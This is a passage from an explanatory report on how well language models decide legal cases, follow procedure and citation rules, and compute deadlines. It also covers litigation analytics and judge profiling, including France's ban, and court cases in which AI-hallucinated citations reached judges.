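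Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar rather than act as a judge. As Posner and Saran report it, GPT-4o then agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant than with that of the unsympathetic one. The judges had been harder on the unsympathetic defendant, so the effect ran in the opposite direction, although Posner and Saran present it as a step towards how the judges decided.

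Their preferred explanation is that models learn the "official story" of judging, in which judges apply settled rules and have little choice. That story appears in both judges' opinions and school textbooks. Training on more opinions probably wouldn't help, because judges who are swayed by sympathy don't write it down. Developers' guardrails may also push a model towards the formal law.

The results for newer models complicate this account. Eight of the fourteen runs of the experiment gave a model the full documents. Sympathy moved the model in the same direction as the judges in three of these runs, moved it the opposite way in one, and had no effect in four. If the official story were the whole explanation, the models should have agreed more.

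### Error, bias or discretion?

The contrast between GPT-4o and the judges shows that they responded to different things. It is harder to say whether the judges went wrong, partly because so few took part. The published percentages fit groups of ten, seven, six and eight judges. If those were the group sizes, the 40% in the table's first row is four judges out of ten, and two more votes to affirm would have made it 60%.

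An odd result in the same data is a reason for caution. The judges affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction far more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured conviction, which no theory of judging predicts. If the counts are right, five of six judges affirmed in the first group and four of ten in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in eight. Three judges had also voted to reverse after writing reasons for affirming. Spamann and Klöhn corrected their votes, and such slips matter in groups this small.

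The 100 GPT-4o runs don't have this problem, but they are repeated draws from one model, not the views of 100 judges. Significance tests on these runs measure how consistently GPT-4o responds, as Posner and Saran acknowledge.

GPT-4o also worked from summaries that it had written itself. It couldn't take in the full trial judgment, which ran to about 164,000 words, or the precedents, which averaged 37,000. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle signs of sympathy, which would explain why only models with the full text responded to them. But by their own description, the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Summarising is more likely to have made the precedent clearer, by reducing a long opinion to its holding.

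The judges also have a legal defence. The precedent was only persuasive, so they were free to reject it. A judge could also reasonably treat remorse as a sign that the defendant had never meant to help the crimes, but none of them gave that reason. An influence that no judge defends in writing looks more like bias than discretion, since a judge exercising discretion can normally say which factor was decisive.

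In the Kansas and Nebraska case, the written reasons point to plain mistakes. Under South Dakota law, the relevant fact is where the parties lived at the time of the accident. Rodgers moved to South Dakota afterwards, and many judges wrote that the parties therefore lived in different states. This error appeared in 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that departed from the expected answer. GPT-4o made the same error in 12 of the 21 wrong decisions that Posner and Saran examined.

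But mistakes alone don't explain the pattern. Judges chose Nebraska law, which gave Parker her full award, in 69% of cases, although the law as the researchers defined it required that choice in only 54%. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought the cap unjust to a badly injured woman. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The effect on the award may also have influenced the error about where the parties lived. Nine of 23 judges made it when it raised her damages, and five of 25 when it lowered them, though these numbers are too small to prove anything.

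The two Wyoming judges who broke the rule to avoid the cap openly cited a public policy exception. One South Dakota judge did mention sympathy in a decision for Kansas, offering "a possible thought on the sympathy scale (I know, I know)", which was that the total awards under the two states' laws didn't differ enormously.

The Wyoming and South Dakota results can't show whether rules constrain judges more than standards do, because the two states differ in what their law favours as well as in its form. Judges followed the law in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases and 22 of 48 South Dakota ones, which fits the usual belief that rules constrain judges more. But a judge who simply finds it natural to apply the law of the place of the accident would appear to follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann recognised this problem themselves.

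South Dakota's law may also lack a single right answer. Klerman and Spamann argue that its courts have in effect turned the standard into a rule favouring the parties' shared home state, but Posner and Saran doubt this. The legal text behind the standard says only that the shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and lists other contacts to weigh, including the place of the injury. One judge who chose Kansas pointed to the rented car, the accident and the medical treatment, all in Kansas. That judge also wrongly supposed that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, but the standard does invite this kind of weighing of contacts.

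If Posner and Saran are right, some of the judges' "errors" in South Dakota were lawful choices, and the true gap between judges and models is smaller than 48 points. GPT-5's perfect score would also mean something different. In 100 South Dakota runs, it never gave the other contacts enough weight to change the result. On Dworkin's view, that could still be the best reading of the law, because two leading cases support it. On Hart's view, the law left a choice open and GPT-5 always made the same one, which is consistent but is little evidence of whether it can weigh the contacts.

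### Close questions and unstable answers

The consistency seen in GPT-5 has not appeared in the models that researchers have tested on evenly matched arguments. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. A model rewrote each case as three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. The researchers asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical wording and the randomness set to zero.

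When run repeatedly on the same questions, Claude 3.5 gave both opposing answers at least once on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers by the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how they weighed the considerations. In a case on commercial speech, for example, the model's answer in some runs was that a restriction went no further than necessary, and in others that it went too far.

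This variation resembles what judges do with a standard, and the split appeals show judges disagreeing on the same questions, but its source is different. Judges who disagree have different experience and convictions, and can be asked to defend them. Here, one model produced both results from the same text, possibly because of tiny differences in how the provider's computers ordered their arithmetic. Judge Kozinski complained in *Pincay* that a litigant's fate could depend on which judge he drew, and with these models it could depend on the run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin.

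A tired judge might well be inconsistent too, but none of these studies gave the same case to the same judge twice, so there is no human figure for comparison.

A consistent answer is not necessarily a good one. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three models but sided with the court's majority only 52.9% of the time, against 53.9% for GPT-4o. Low scores are unsurprising on cases that divided the judges. The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time, which may reflect similar training or summaries that favoured one side.

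These models date from 2024, and GPT-4o was also inconsistent in the war crimes case. When Posner and Saran reran it with the same settings, which should have reproduced each answer, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. Independent random decisions with the same affirmance rate in each combination would have changed about 20. Most of the changes must have come where the precedent favoured reversal, since GPT-4o's decisions almost never varied when the precedent favoured conviction.

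A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question, as Jonathan Choi found when he put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 paraphrases each. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports similar shifts when the format of a question changes. It also found at best a moderate correlation between models' and people's judgements of what ordinary words in legal texts mean. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether legal texts were ambiguous in eight Ninth Circuit cases, and it disagreed with the court half the time. That is no better than chance, though eight cases is a very small sample.

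However, GPT-5's results on the car accident held up when the prompt changed. Posner and Saran told the model that it was in an experiment and which details they had set deliberately, and it still followed the law in every run. Differences between the models and between the questions may each explain part of the contrast. When the legal materials point to one answer, a strong model finds it however the question is worded, but small variations in wording or computation can determine its answer to a question that divided three appeals judges.

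In a real case, the parties also try to persuade the judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a judge must be open to argument but should not favour a side because it has the better advocate. They took fifteen split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four models write arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then each acted as judge 1,200 times. Sides were assigned to the advocates at random, so a judge who considered only the merits should have found for each advocate about half the time.

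All twenty model judges favoured the more persuasive advocates. Averaged over every pairing, the more persuasive advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive between 63% and 90% of the time. Large commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the less easily swayed.

Some of that influence may be proper, since a stronger advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis also gave every advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weaker advocates lost because they lacked good points, the summary should have closed most of the gap. For most judges the gap hardly changed, which suggests that presentation mattered a good deal. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low score can be misleading, because a judge that can't tell a good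 argument from a bad one, and picks at random or by the order of the briefs, would look as hard to sway as one that weighs the arguments independently.

### Is formalism a merit or a defect?

A litigant with the law on her side would probably prefer GPT-5 to a panel of judges that follows the law 52% of the time. Posner and Saran present the case for this view using a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical program, not a language model, predicted that risk better than the judges, and the study estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no rise in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also weighed the seriousness of the charge, which the statute deliberately excluded.

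Posner and Saran nevertheless conclude, with hesitation, that GPT-4o is not the better judge. They argue that few legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity, that law is incomplete, and that judges' willingness to bend it can prevent results the public would find absurd. They also argue that GPT-4o decided like law students, and nobody thinks students judge better than professionals.

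That argument has two weaknesses. Experience presumably makes judges better at most things, but not necessarily at everything, and students might well be better at ignoring a defendant's charm when the law makes it irrelevant. The argument also depends on models resembling students, and that resemblance has faded in the models that follow precedent almost without fail.

Their worry about explanation is harder to answer. A machine that fully copied the judges would decide on grounds such as sympathy and then cite only precedent. Few people would accept that from a machine, and it is uncomfortable to find it in judges. A formalist model at least gives reasons that match its results, but it is unclear whether those reasons caused the results, because nobody can yet say in detail how a model arrives at an answer.

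Posner and Saran would limit AI judging to low-stakes disputes that require only applying rules mechanically, with a human judge able to review the result. Other critics go further. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that asking models what a legal text means makes judging more objective. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) introduces an article that calls the models' answers brittle and arbitrary and argues that the usual reasons for relying on them don't suit the work of a judge.

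Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, thinks language models can help show how people ordinarily use a word. But Harvard Law School reports that he would not ask ChatGPT the actual question before the court, such as whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping".

Models are also less reliably competent outside these experiments, which supplied every document a judge needed. Most of the models wrote sensible opinions under those conditions. In the Polish procurement exam, where candidates had to apply the law to a dispute, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reported that the models' factual correctness was 72% on average and their legal reasoning was below 40%. One examiner commented that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

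The late paper differs from the war crimes appeal because *Pioneer* requires judges to consider all the relevant circumstances, so even a strict formalist has to weigh the opponent's sharp practice or the lawyer's usual diligence. A formalist model may wrongly treat the four factors as though they had a settled answer, as GPT-5 did with South Dakota's standard.

The lawyer wants to know what a particular judge will probably do, not how the model would decide the case. A model that reports the law correctly can still be poor at predicting a judge's decision. In the car accident case, GPT-5's answers would have correctly predicted the decisions of 32 of the 61 judges.

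## Can the tools learn the procedure and habits of a particular court?

Predicting what a particular judge will do requires knowing that judge's court as well as the law. Some of this knowledge is public and exact, such as the number of days a party has to respond. Some appears only as a pattern across past rulings, and lawyers learn the rest by spending time in the courtroom.

### Which procedure a tool could look up

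In US federal courts, national rules apply in every district, and each district adds local rules on matters such as the length of briefs. Many judges also issue standing orders, which are their own written instructions for cases in their courtrooms. A standing order might require any request for more time to arrive two days before the deadline. Appeals courts also apply standards of review, which set how closely they examine a ruling. They decide questions of law afresh. They overturn a judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and discretionary choices, such as whether to excuse a late filing, only for abuse of discretion.

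Most of this is public, so a search step could fetch it. The text still leaves something for the lawyer to work out.

| Matter | Where a tool could find it | What remains to work out |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | Official text | Which rule fits the situation |
| Local rules | The court's website | Which version applies, and whether it conflicts with a national rule |
| Standing orders | Usually the judge's page on that website | Whether the order covers this kind of request |
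| Deadlines | Sometimes a court order, otherwise a rule plus an event | Which event started the clock |
| Standards of review | Appeals court opinions | Whether the issue is one of law, fact or discretion |
| How readily the judge forgives lateness | Past rulings, in part | Why the judge ruled that way |

The choice of standard affected the result in *Ahanchian*, where the appeals court withheld its usual deference to the trial judge because skipping factors is an error of law.

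### Tests on civil procedure and formal rules

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide to US civil procedure, along with the law needed to answer them. GPT-4o did best, with 73.7% right. In one question, Marla had left Montana for a two-year course in Denver and had no firm plans for afterwards. A person's domicile is the state where she lives and intends to stay indefinitely. Many models chose Montana because the course would end, but an open-ended plan is enough under the law, so her domicile was Colorado.

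Mishra and colleagues then had a program built on GPT-4o check each step of the models' reasoning for errors. By its count, only 44.5% of GPT-4o's answers were both right and free of reasoning errors. That figure is probably too low. When people graded GPT-4-turbo on 30 of the questions, 60% of its answers were right and 50% were right with sound reasoning, a gap of 10 points. The program's grades for the same model on the full set gave a gap of 31 points. In one published example, the program marked a step as wrong for calling Marla's intentions ambiguous, though the paper itself calls her plans ambiguous. All five models are now old, so the study is better evidence of the type of error than of its frequency. Most of the faulty steps misread the law or the facts the model had been given.

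A newer test covers citation form, where the rules leave almost no room for argument. The *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages, prescribes how American lawyers cite every kind of source, down to the italics. Courts sometimes enforce it, and in 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned lawyers that it would disregard case citations without exact page references.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez 2025, revised 2026) gave six current models complete and accurate details of each source and asked only for the formatted citation. On average, the models produced a fully correct citation 42.6% of the time, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. Even one wrong typeface made an answer wrong. The models did better on citations for briefs and other court papers (57.7%) than on those for law review footnotes (27.5%).

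Some mistakes went beyond typography. One model dropped the words "on other grounds" from the note that a higher court had reversed *Dunbar v. State*, a Florida case. Those words mean that the reversal was unrelated to the point a lawyer would cite the case for, so omitting them makes usable authority look worthless.

Giving the models the relevant rules helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.1% when its prompt included the right pages of the manual. This was a best case for RAG, because the researchers chose the pages themselves. Accuracy rose further when the model only identified the parts of a citation and ordinary code applied the rules. This method averaged 75.0% across the six models and reached 85.5% with Claude Opus 5.

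Dahl and Martínez also entered OpenAI's models in the citation contests that five law reviews use to select student editors. In four of the contests, the model scored below every student who won a place. They tested o3 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

Court papers must meet formal requirements. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. It left the exam's drafting paper out of the scores because models so often broke the rules on matters such as party lists, affidavits and signatures, even when the text made legal sense. Templates would fix many of these errors. Dahl and Martínez note that little is known about how well AI follows local rules and standing orders, which are less uniform than a citation manual and change more often.

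### Deadlines

*Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines and calls deadline calculation "purely algorithmic". Its example is German law, under which a period triggered by an event begins the next day, and a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs to the next working day. Code can apply those rules without error. But the paralegal in *Pincay* picked the wrong period, and correct arithmetic wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

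Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, tested the reading and the counting separately on six judgments of the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, one of which fell under two statutes and so counted as two cases. An employee normally has three months less a day to bring a claim, and a compulsory conciliation period can stop the clock. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the statute and the judgment, with the sentences that revealed the answer removed. It found the exact last day in three of the six cases that contained enough dates to compute one, and correctly decided whether the claim was late in three of all seven. In two of its wrong answers, the model's working showed that the claim was late, but it concluded that the claim was in time.

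Ordinary code, using dates that people had checked, matched the tribunal in six of the seven judgments. The seventh didn't mention the conciliation dates.

The results were weaker when a model had to extract the dates for the code. The researchers shifted the dates in the seven cases to create 427 variants and had a small version of Google's Gemma extract them. The combined system answered two thirds of the variants and got 90.2% of those right, while Gemma alone got 61.2% of the same variants right. If abstentions count as errors, Gemma alone did slightly better, by 64.6% to 60.4%. The same code also produced the answer key, so the test couldn't have exposed a misreading of the statute.

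Most of the remaining problems came from choosing the event that starts the time limit. In one run, the extractor took the dismissal date from the claimant's argument, which the tribunal had rejected. Another case depended on whether several acts counted as one continuing act. The appeal tribunal held that the lower tribunal was entitled to take the view it did, which suggests that the opposite view was arguable too. When a deadline depends on a disputed legal question like this, *Time as Structure* recommends showing the lawyer each possible date and its consequences.

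### How analytics products count a judge's rulings

Litigation analytics products estimate habits that no rule book records, such as how often a judge forgives late filings. They do this by counting events in the docket, the court's running list of everything the parties file and the judge orders in a case.

The software first labels each docket entry. vLex's *Using Federal Analytics*, a help page for its product Docket Alarm, describes more than 220 labels, such as "Motion to Dismiss" and "Motion for Sanctions". The software then has to connect each motion with the order that decided it, which may come months and dozens of entries later. Lex Machina, a competitor, links the motion, the replies and the order into what it calls a motion chain. Finally, the software codes each result as granted, denied or partly granted, and divides the number of grants by the number of rulings to get a judge's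 grant rate, which a user can compare with the court's.

The products differ in what they cover. Lex Machina examines eight types of motion in depth, and its published examples involve requests to dismiss, transfer, pause or decide a case, not requests to excuse a late filing. It reports the median time to a ruling, while Docket Alarm reports the average. One motion that waits two years can raise a judge's average a lot but barely change the median. Trellis's judge profiles include career history and political affiliation, according to its *What types of judge analytics are available*. Westlaw offers judges' ruling tendencies and average time to rule, according to Thomson Reuters' *Use Litigation Analytics*. *Litigation Analytics* (Vacek et al., 2019) describes the machine learning that extracts motions and orders for Westlaw.

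The vendors say more about what they count than about how often they make mistakes in counting. Lex Machina says its attorneys test the system for accuracy and completeness, but its description gives no error rate. The best outside check dates from 2019, when 27 librarians put 16 practical questions to seven products, as ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal* reports. One question was how many times the law firm Irell & Manella had appeared before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware. LawSites' *Legal analytics products deliver widely divergent results, study shows* (2019) says the answers differed widely, although the question required only counting appearances, not interpreting rulings. The products have changed since, but Legaltech Hub's *Litigation Analytics* still warns that results vary with coverage and with the handling of missing or mislabelled entries.

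### Twelve motions out of twenty

Suppose a perfectly accurate product shows that the judge in the late-paper case has ruled on 20 requests to excuse a missed deadline and granted 12. The estimated rate is 60%, but 20 rulings are a small sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.6), *n* is the number of rulings (20) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the court's average were 45%, these figures couldn't show that this judge was more lenient than the others. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 370 rulings, which is probably more requests of this kind than most judges ever decide.

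The interval also assumes that the 20 requests were alike, and they won't have been. Suppose the judge granted all eight requests that the other side didn't oppose. The judge then granted four of the 12 contested requests, or 33%, with an interval of about 14% to 61%. A lawyer facing an opponent who will object needs the lower figure, though it is even less certain. The vLex help page advises users to filter by type of case, because a judge might often dismiss contract cases and rarely dismiss patent cases. That is good advice, but every filter leaves fewer rulings to count.

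With numbers this small, the list of rulings is more useful than the percentage. Docket Alarm lets a user open the cases behind the denied motions. If the judge gave reasons, the lawyer could read eight denials and learn whether the judge objected to careless calendar-keeping, late apologies or something in the cases themselves.

### Predicting how a case will end

Researchers have also used court records to forecast the outcomes of whole cases. Many earlier studies made this too easy by relying on information that appears only with the decision, such as the court's findings of fact. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) instead used only what the parties and the court had filed by the time of the forecast.

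Researchers used 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in twelve states. A language model extracted details such as the parties, the claims and the status of motions from each of 835,190 documents. A statistical model then estimated, after each filing, the chance that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers trained this statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

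The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it gave forecasts that strong for only about one filing in twenty. The strongest signal was the outcome of similar earlier cases. This resembles Levi's reasoning by example, though the model measures only how similar the texts are.

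Lera and colleagues compared the full model with one given only basic facts, such as the type of case and the court. The extra information helped mainly where the result was already fairly clear. When the two models disagreed, the full model was right 90% of the time on the most predictable cases but had no advantage on the least predictable ones. Forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers accounted for hard cases lasting longer.

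The identity of the judge and the law firms added little to Lera and colleagues' forecasts of how lawsuits end. This weakens the case for judge profiles but doesn't settle how useful they are. They point out that a judge's influence may already be reflected in the results of similar cases. A judge's habits also probably matter more to a discretionary ruling on a three-day delay than to who wins.

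### What the record leaves out

Some entries in the record are misleading. Parties who settle often just ask the court to dismiss the case, and Lera and colleagues had to count those dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. Some of the losses their model confidently predicted may therefore be cases in which the defendant paid. The record also omits the negotiations and any evidence that neither side filed.

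Dockets are better than published opinions for studying routine rulings because they include the short orders granting extra time, which opinions leave out. But these orders seldom give a reason. Coverage of state courts is also uneven, and vLex tells users to check whether its product labels outcomes in their state.

Judges also do much of their work aloud. After a hearing, the docket may show only that the judge granted a motion for reasons given in court, and a lawyer who wants those reasons has to order a transcript. If a judge's sceptical question persuades a lawyer to withdraw a request, the judge makes no ruling that a tool could count. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) simulates the questions that individual U.S. Supreme Court justices would ask at oral argument. This is feasible partly because the Court publishes transcripts of its arguments, which trial courts seldom do.

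In criminal cases, prosecutors decide whom to charge, with which offence, and what to offer in return for a guilty plea. A case they decline leaves no docket, and most of the cases they bring end in a plea. A judge's average sentence therefore reflects which cases prosecutors brought and on what terms, as well as the judge's severity.

Even a full explanation may omit what influenced the judge. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy, though it had influenced their decisions.

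The record has another gap that better data collection wouldn't close, because lawyers adapt to judges. Those who expect a refusal, as a regular in the *Ahanchian* courtroom would have, may never make a request. A strict judge may therefore see only the most deserving requests and grant many of them, while a lenient judge attracts weak ones and refuses many, so either could have a grant rate of 60%.

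This makes it difficult to say why some cases are hard to predict. Hart would expect some cases to stay open until a judge decides them, but a case may also look open only because the decisive evidence was never in the file. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The argument over profiling judges

France has restricted this kind of analysis by law. Verfassungsblog (2019) traces the law to a non-profit website, built by Michaël Benesty, that let anyone see how French judges varied in asylum cases. Judges protested, and their union published critical articles. A government commission recommended reform in 2017, and the law took effect in March 2019.

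Article 33 forbids reusing judges' identity data for the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices, as translated in Artificial Lawyer's *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* (2019). It also protects court clerks. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison. The translated text covers any reuse, although press reports described a ban on publishing. On that wording, a research tool that told a lawyer how a named French judge treats late filings would seem to break the law.

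The same reform made court decisions free to the public online. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* explains that the restriction on using them was meant to limit forum shopping, the practice of choosing a court for its likely result. Shefet (2020), in *Profiling of judges*, adds that the profiles are meant to expose a judge's personal predilections and perhaps bias. Supporters of the ban can also argue that a site that labels a judge hostile to plaintiffs based on 20 motions may be describing a chance pattern, and that the judge can hardly respond.

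Philippe Glaser, a Paris lawyer, thought France's ban on naming judges would change little. He told Legal Futures, in *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*, that panels make most French decisions and that nobody can know a panel's members in advance. Companies could still compare decisions without names. If he is right, there was little forum shopping for the ban to prevent. Forum shopping is a greater concern in the United States, where a single judge usually handles a trial case and some federal courthouses have only one judge.

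The ban also leaves lawyers open to analysis. *Performance in the Courtroom* (Boniol, El Hamdani and colleagues, 2020) used French appeal judgments to rank lawyers by measures that included their ratio of wins to losses, with the aim of reducing the advantage of people who already know the legal system. Judge profiles can be defended on similar grounds. A partner who has appeared before a judge for twenty years knows that judge's habits, and no statute can prevent this. Publishing counts of the judge's decisions gives newcomers part of that knowledge. It also lets the public see whether the outcome of an asylum claim depends on who hears it, the kind of unfairness that Judge Kozinski complained of in *Pincay*.

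Lera and colleagues warn that forecasts may be most accurate in routine cases, where companies that sue in bulk often face people without lawyers. The companies are better placed to buy and use the forecasts.

The French law seems too broad because it treats a careful study of thousands of asylum rulings the same way as a crude score based on a few motions. Requiring publishers to show the number of rulings, the range of uncertainty and the mix of cases behind each rate would deal with the crude scores and leave the asylum study legal.

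## What happens when a wrong citation reaches a court?

A few researchers now use court decisions to count the mistakes that lawyers and others make with AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has the largest collection. He started it in April 2025 because there was little data on how often AI errors reached courts.

### Charlotin's database

Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a court's decision about a filing. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content hallucinated by AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used. The errors include invented cases, false quotations, and real authorities cited for things they don't support.

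The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 19 October, Demir reports, it listed 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and later additions will probably raise it, but the decline still looks real. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases "all things considered".

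The explanation is less certain. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented cases more often than a ChatGPT model from mid-2024, so newer models are not always better. Chatbots that search the web would invent fewer cases, and lawyers who had read about other lawyers' fines would file fewer invented ones. The errors may also be shifting towards real cases cited for the wrong holding.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The database lists no tool for about four fifths of the lawyers' entries. Among the rest, ChatGPT is the most common, but 30 to 40 entries list a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or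 Lexis.

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026, up from 76 eight weeks earlier (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee's list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases.

### Why the count gives no error rate

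The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many of those contain a wrong citation. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one in 41,000. But the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that someone caught, as the article acknowledges, so the result measures how often a judge writes about an AI error.

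A rising count doesn't show that the tools are getting worse, either. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share with an error halved, the number of faulty filings would still rise by half. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Self-represented people make up most of both lists, but nobody knows how many of them use AI or how many of their opponents' lawyers do. Lee warns that his percentages don't show which group makes more errors.

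Misused real authorities are harder to spot than invented cases, so their 42% share is probably an underestimate. Opposing lawyers don't always check for errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because the opposing lawyers had not spotted the fabrications or reported them.

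Lee told the Guardian that the UK cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts never publish their decisions. A judge can also ignore a bad citation, in which case it does not appear in any list.

### How the errors came to light

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first of these cases to become widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight, and the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, partly because his firm's subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. At least six of the decisions the brief cited did not exist.

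The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and said so. Mata's lawyers then stood by the cases and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge Kevin Castel's observation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what the lawyers did after the airline challenged the citations.

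Three years later, a brief caught a court's attention even though all the cases it cited were real. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerned a man appealing against a sentence lengthened for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a member of staff upload the lower court's papers to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

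Three quotations in the brief appeared in none of the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In the other case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set aside an increase because of how the trial judge counted participants, which had nothing to do with Farris's argument. The defendant in that case had admitted to being a supervisor.

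Howe accepted full responsibility and had no disciplinary record in forty years of practice. The court still removed him, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent its opinion to the chief judge and the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk. The court also cited the study by Magesh and colleagues for the point that errors remain a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

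Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Like *Farris*, the case suggests that a trusted brand can lead people to check less.

Courts rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes, and that safeguard fails if both sides make the same one. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge removed the lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited cases that don't exist, calling it "an unusual scenario" (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

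In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use an AI research tool.

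Judges' orders have contained such errors too. In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities fraud suit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted words that did not appear in them. He withdrew the opinion and later told a US senator that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of his chambers, and that the court had issued the opinion before the usual review. The duties that courts apply to lawyers do not cover such errors, because judges do not sign their opinions under threat of sanctions.

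### The duties behind the penalties

Courts have mostly dealt with AI errors under rules that are older than the tools. In federal civil cases, the main one is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer or self-represented person who signs a paper certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. As Judge Castel put it, an invented case is not existing law. A judge who finds a breach may impose a sanction, but only as severe as needed to deter repetition.

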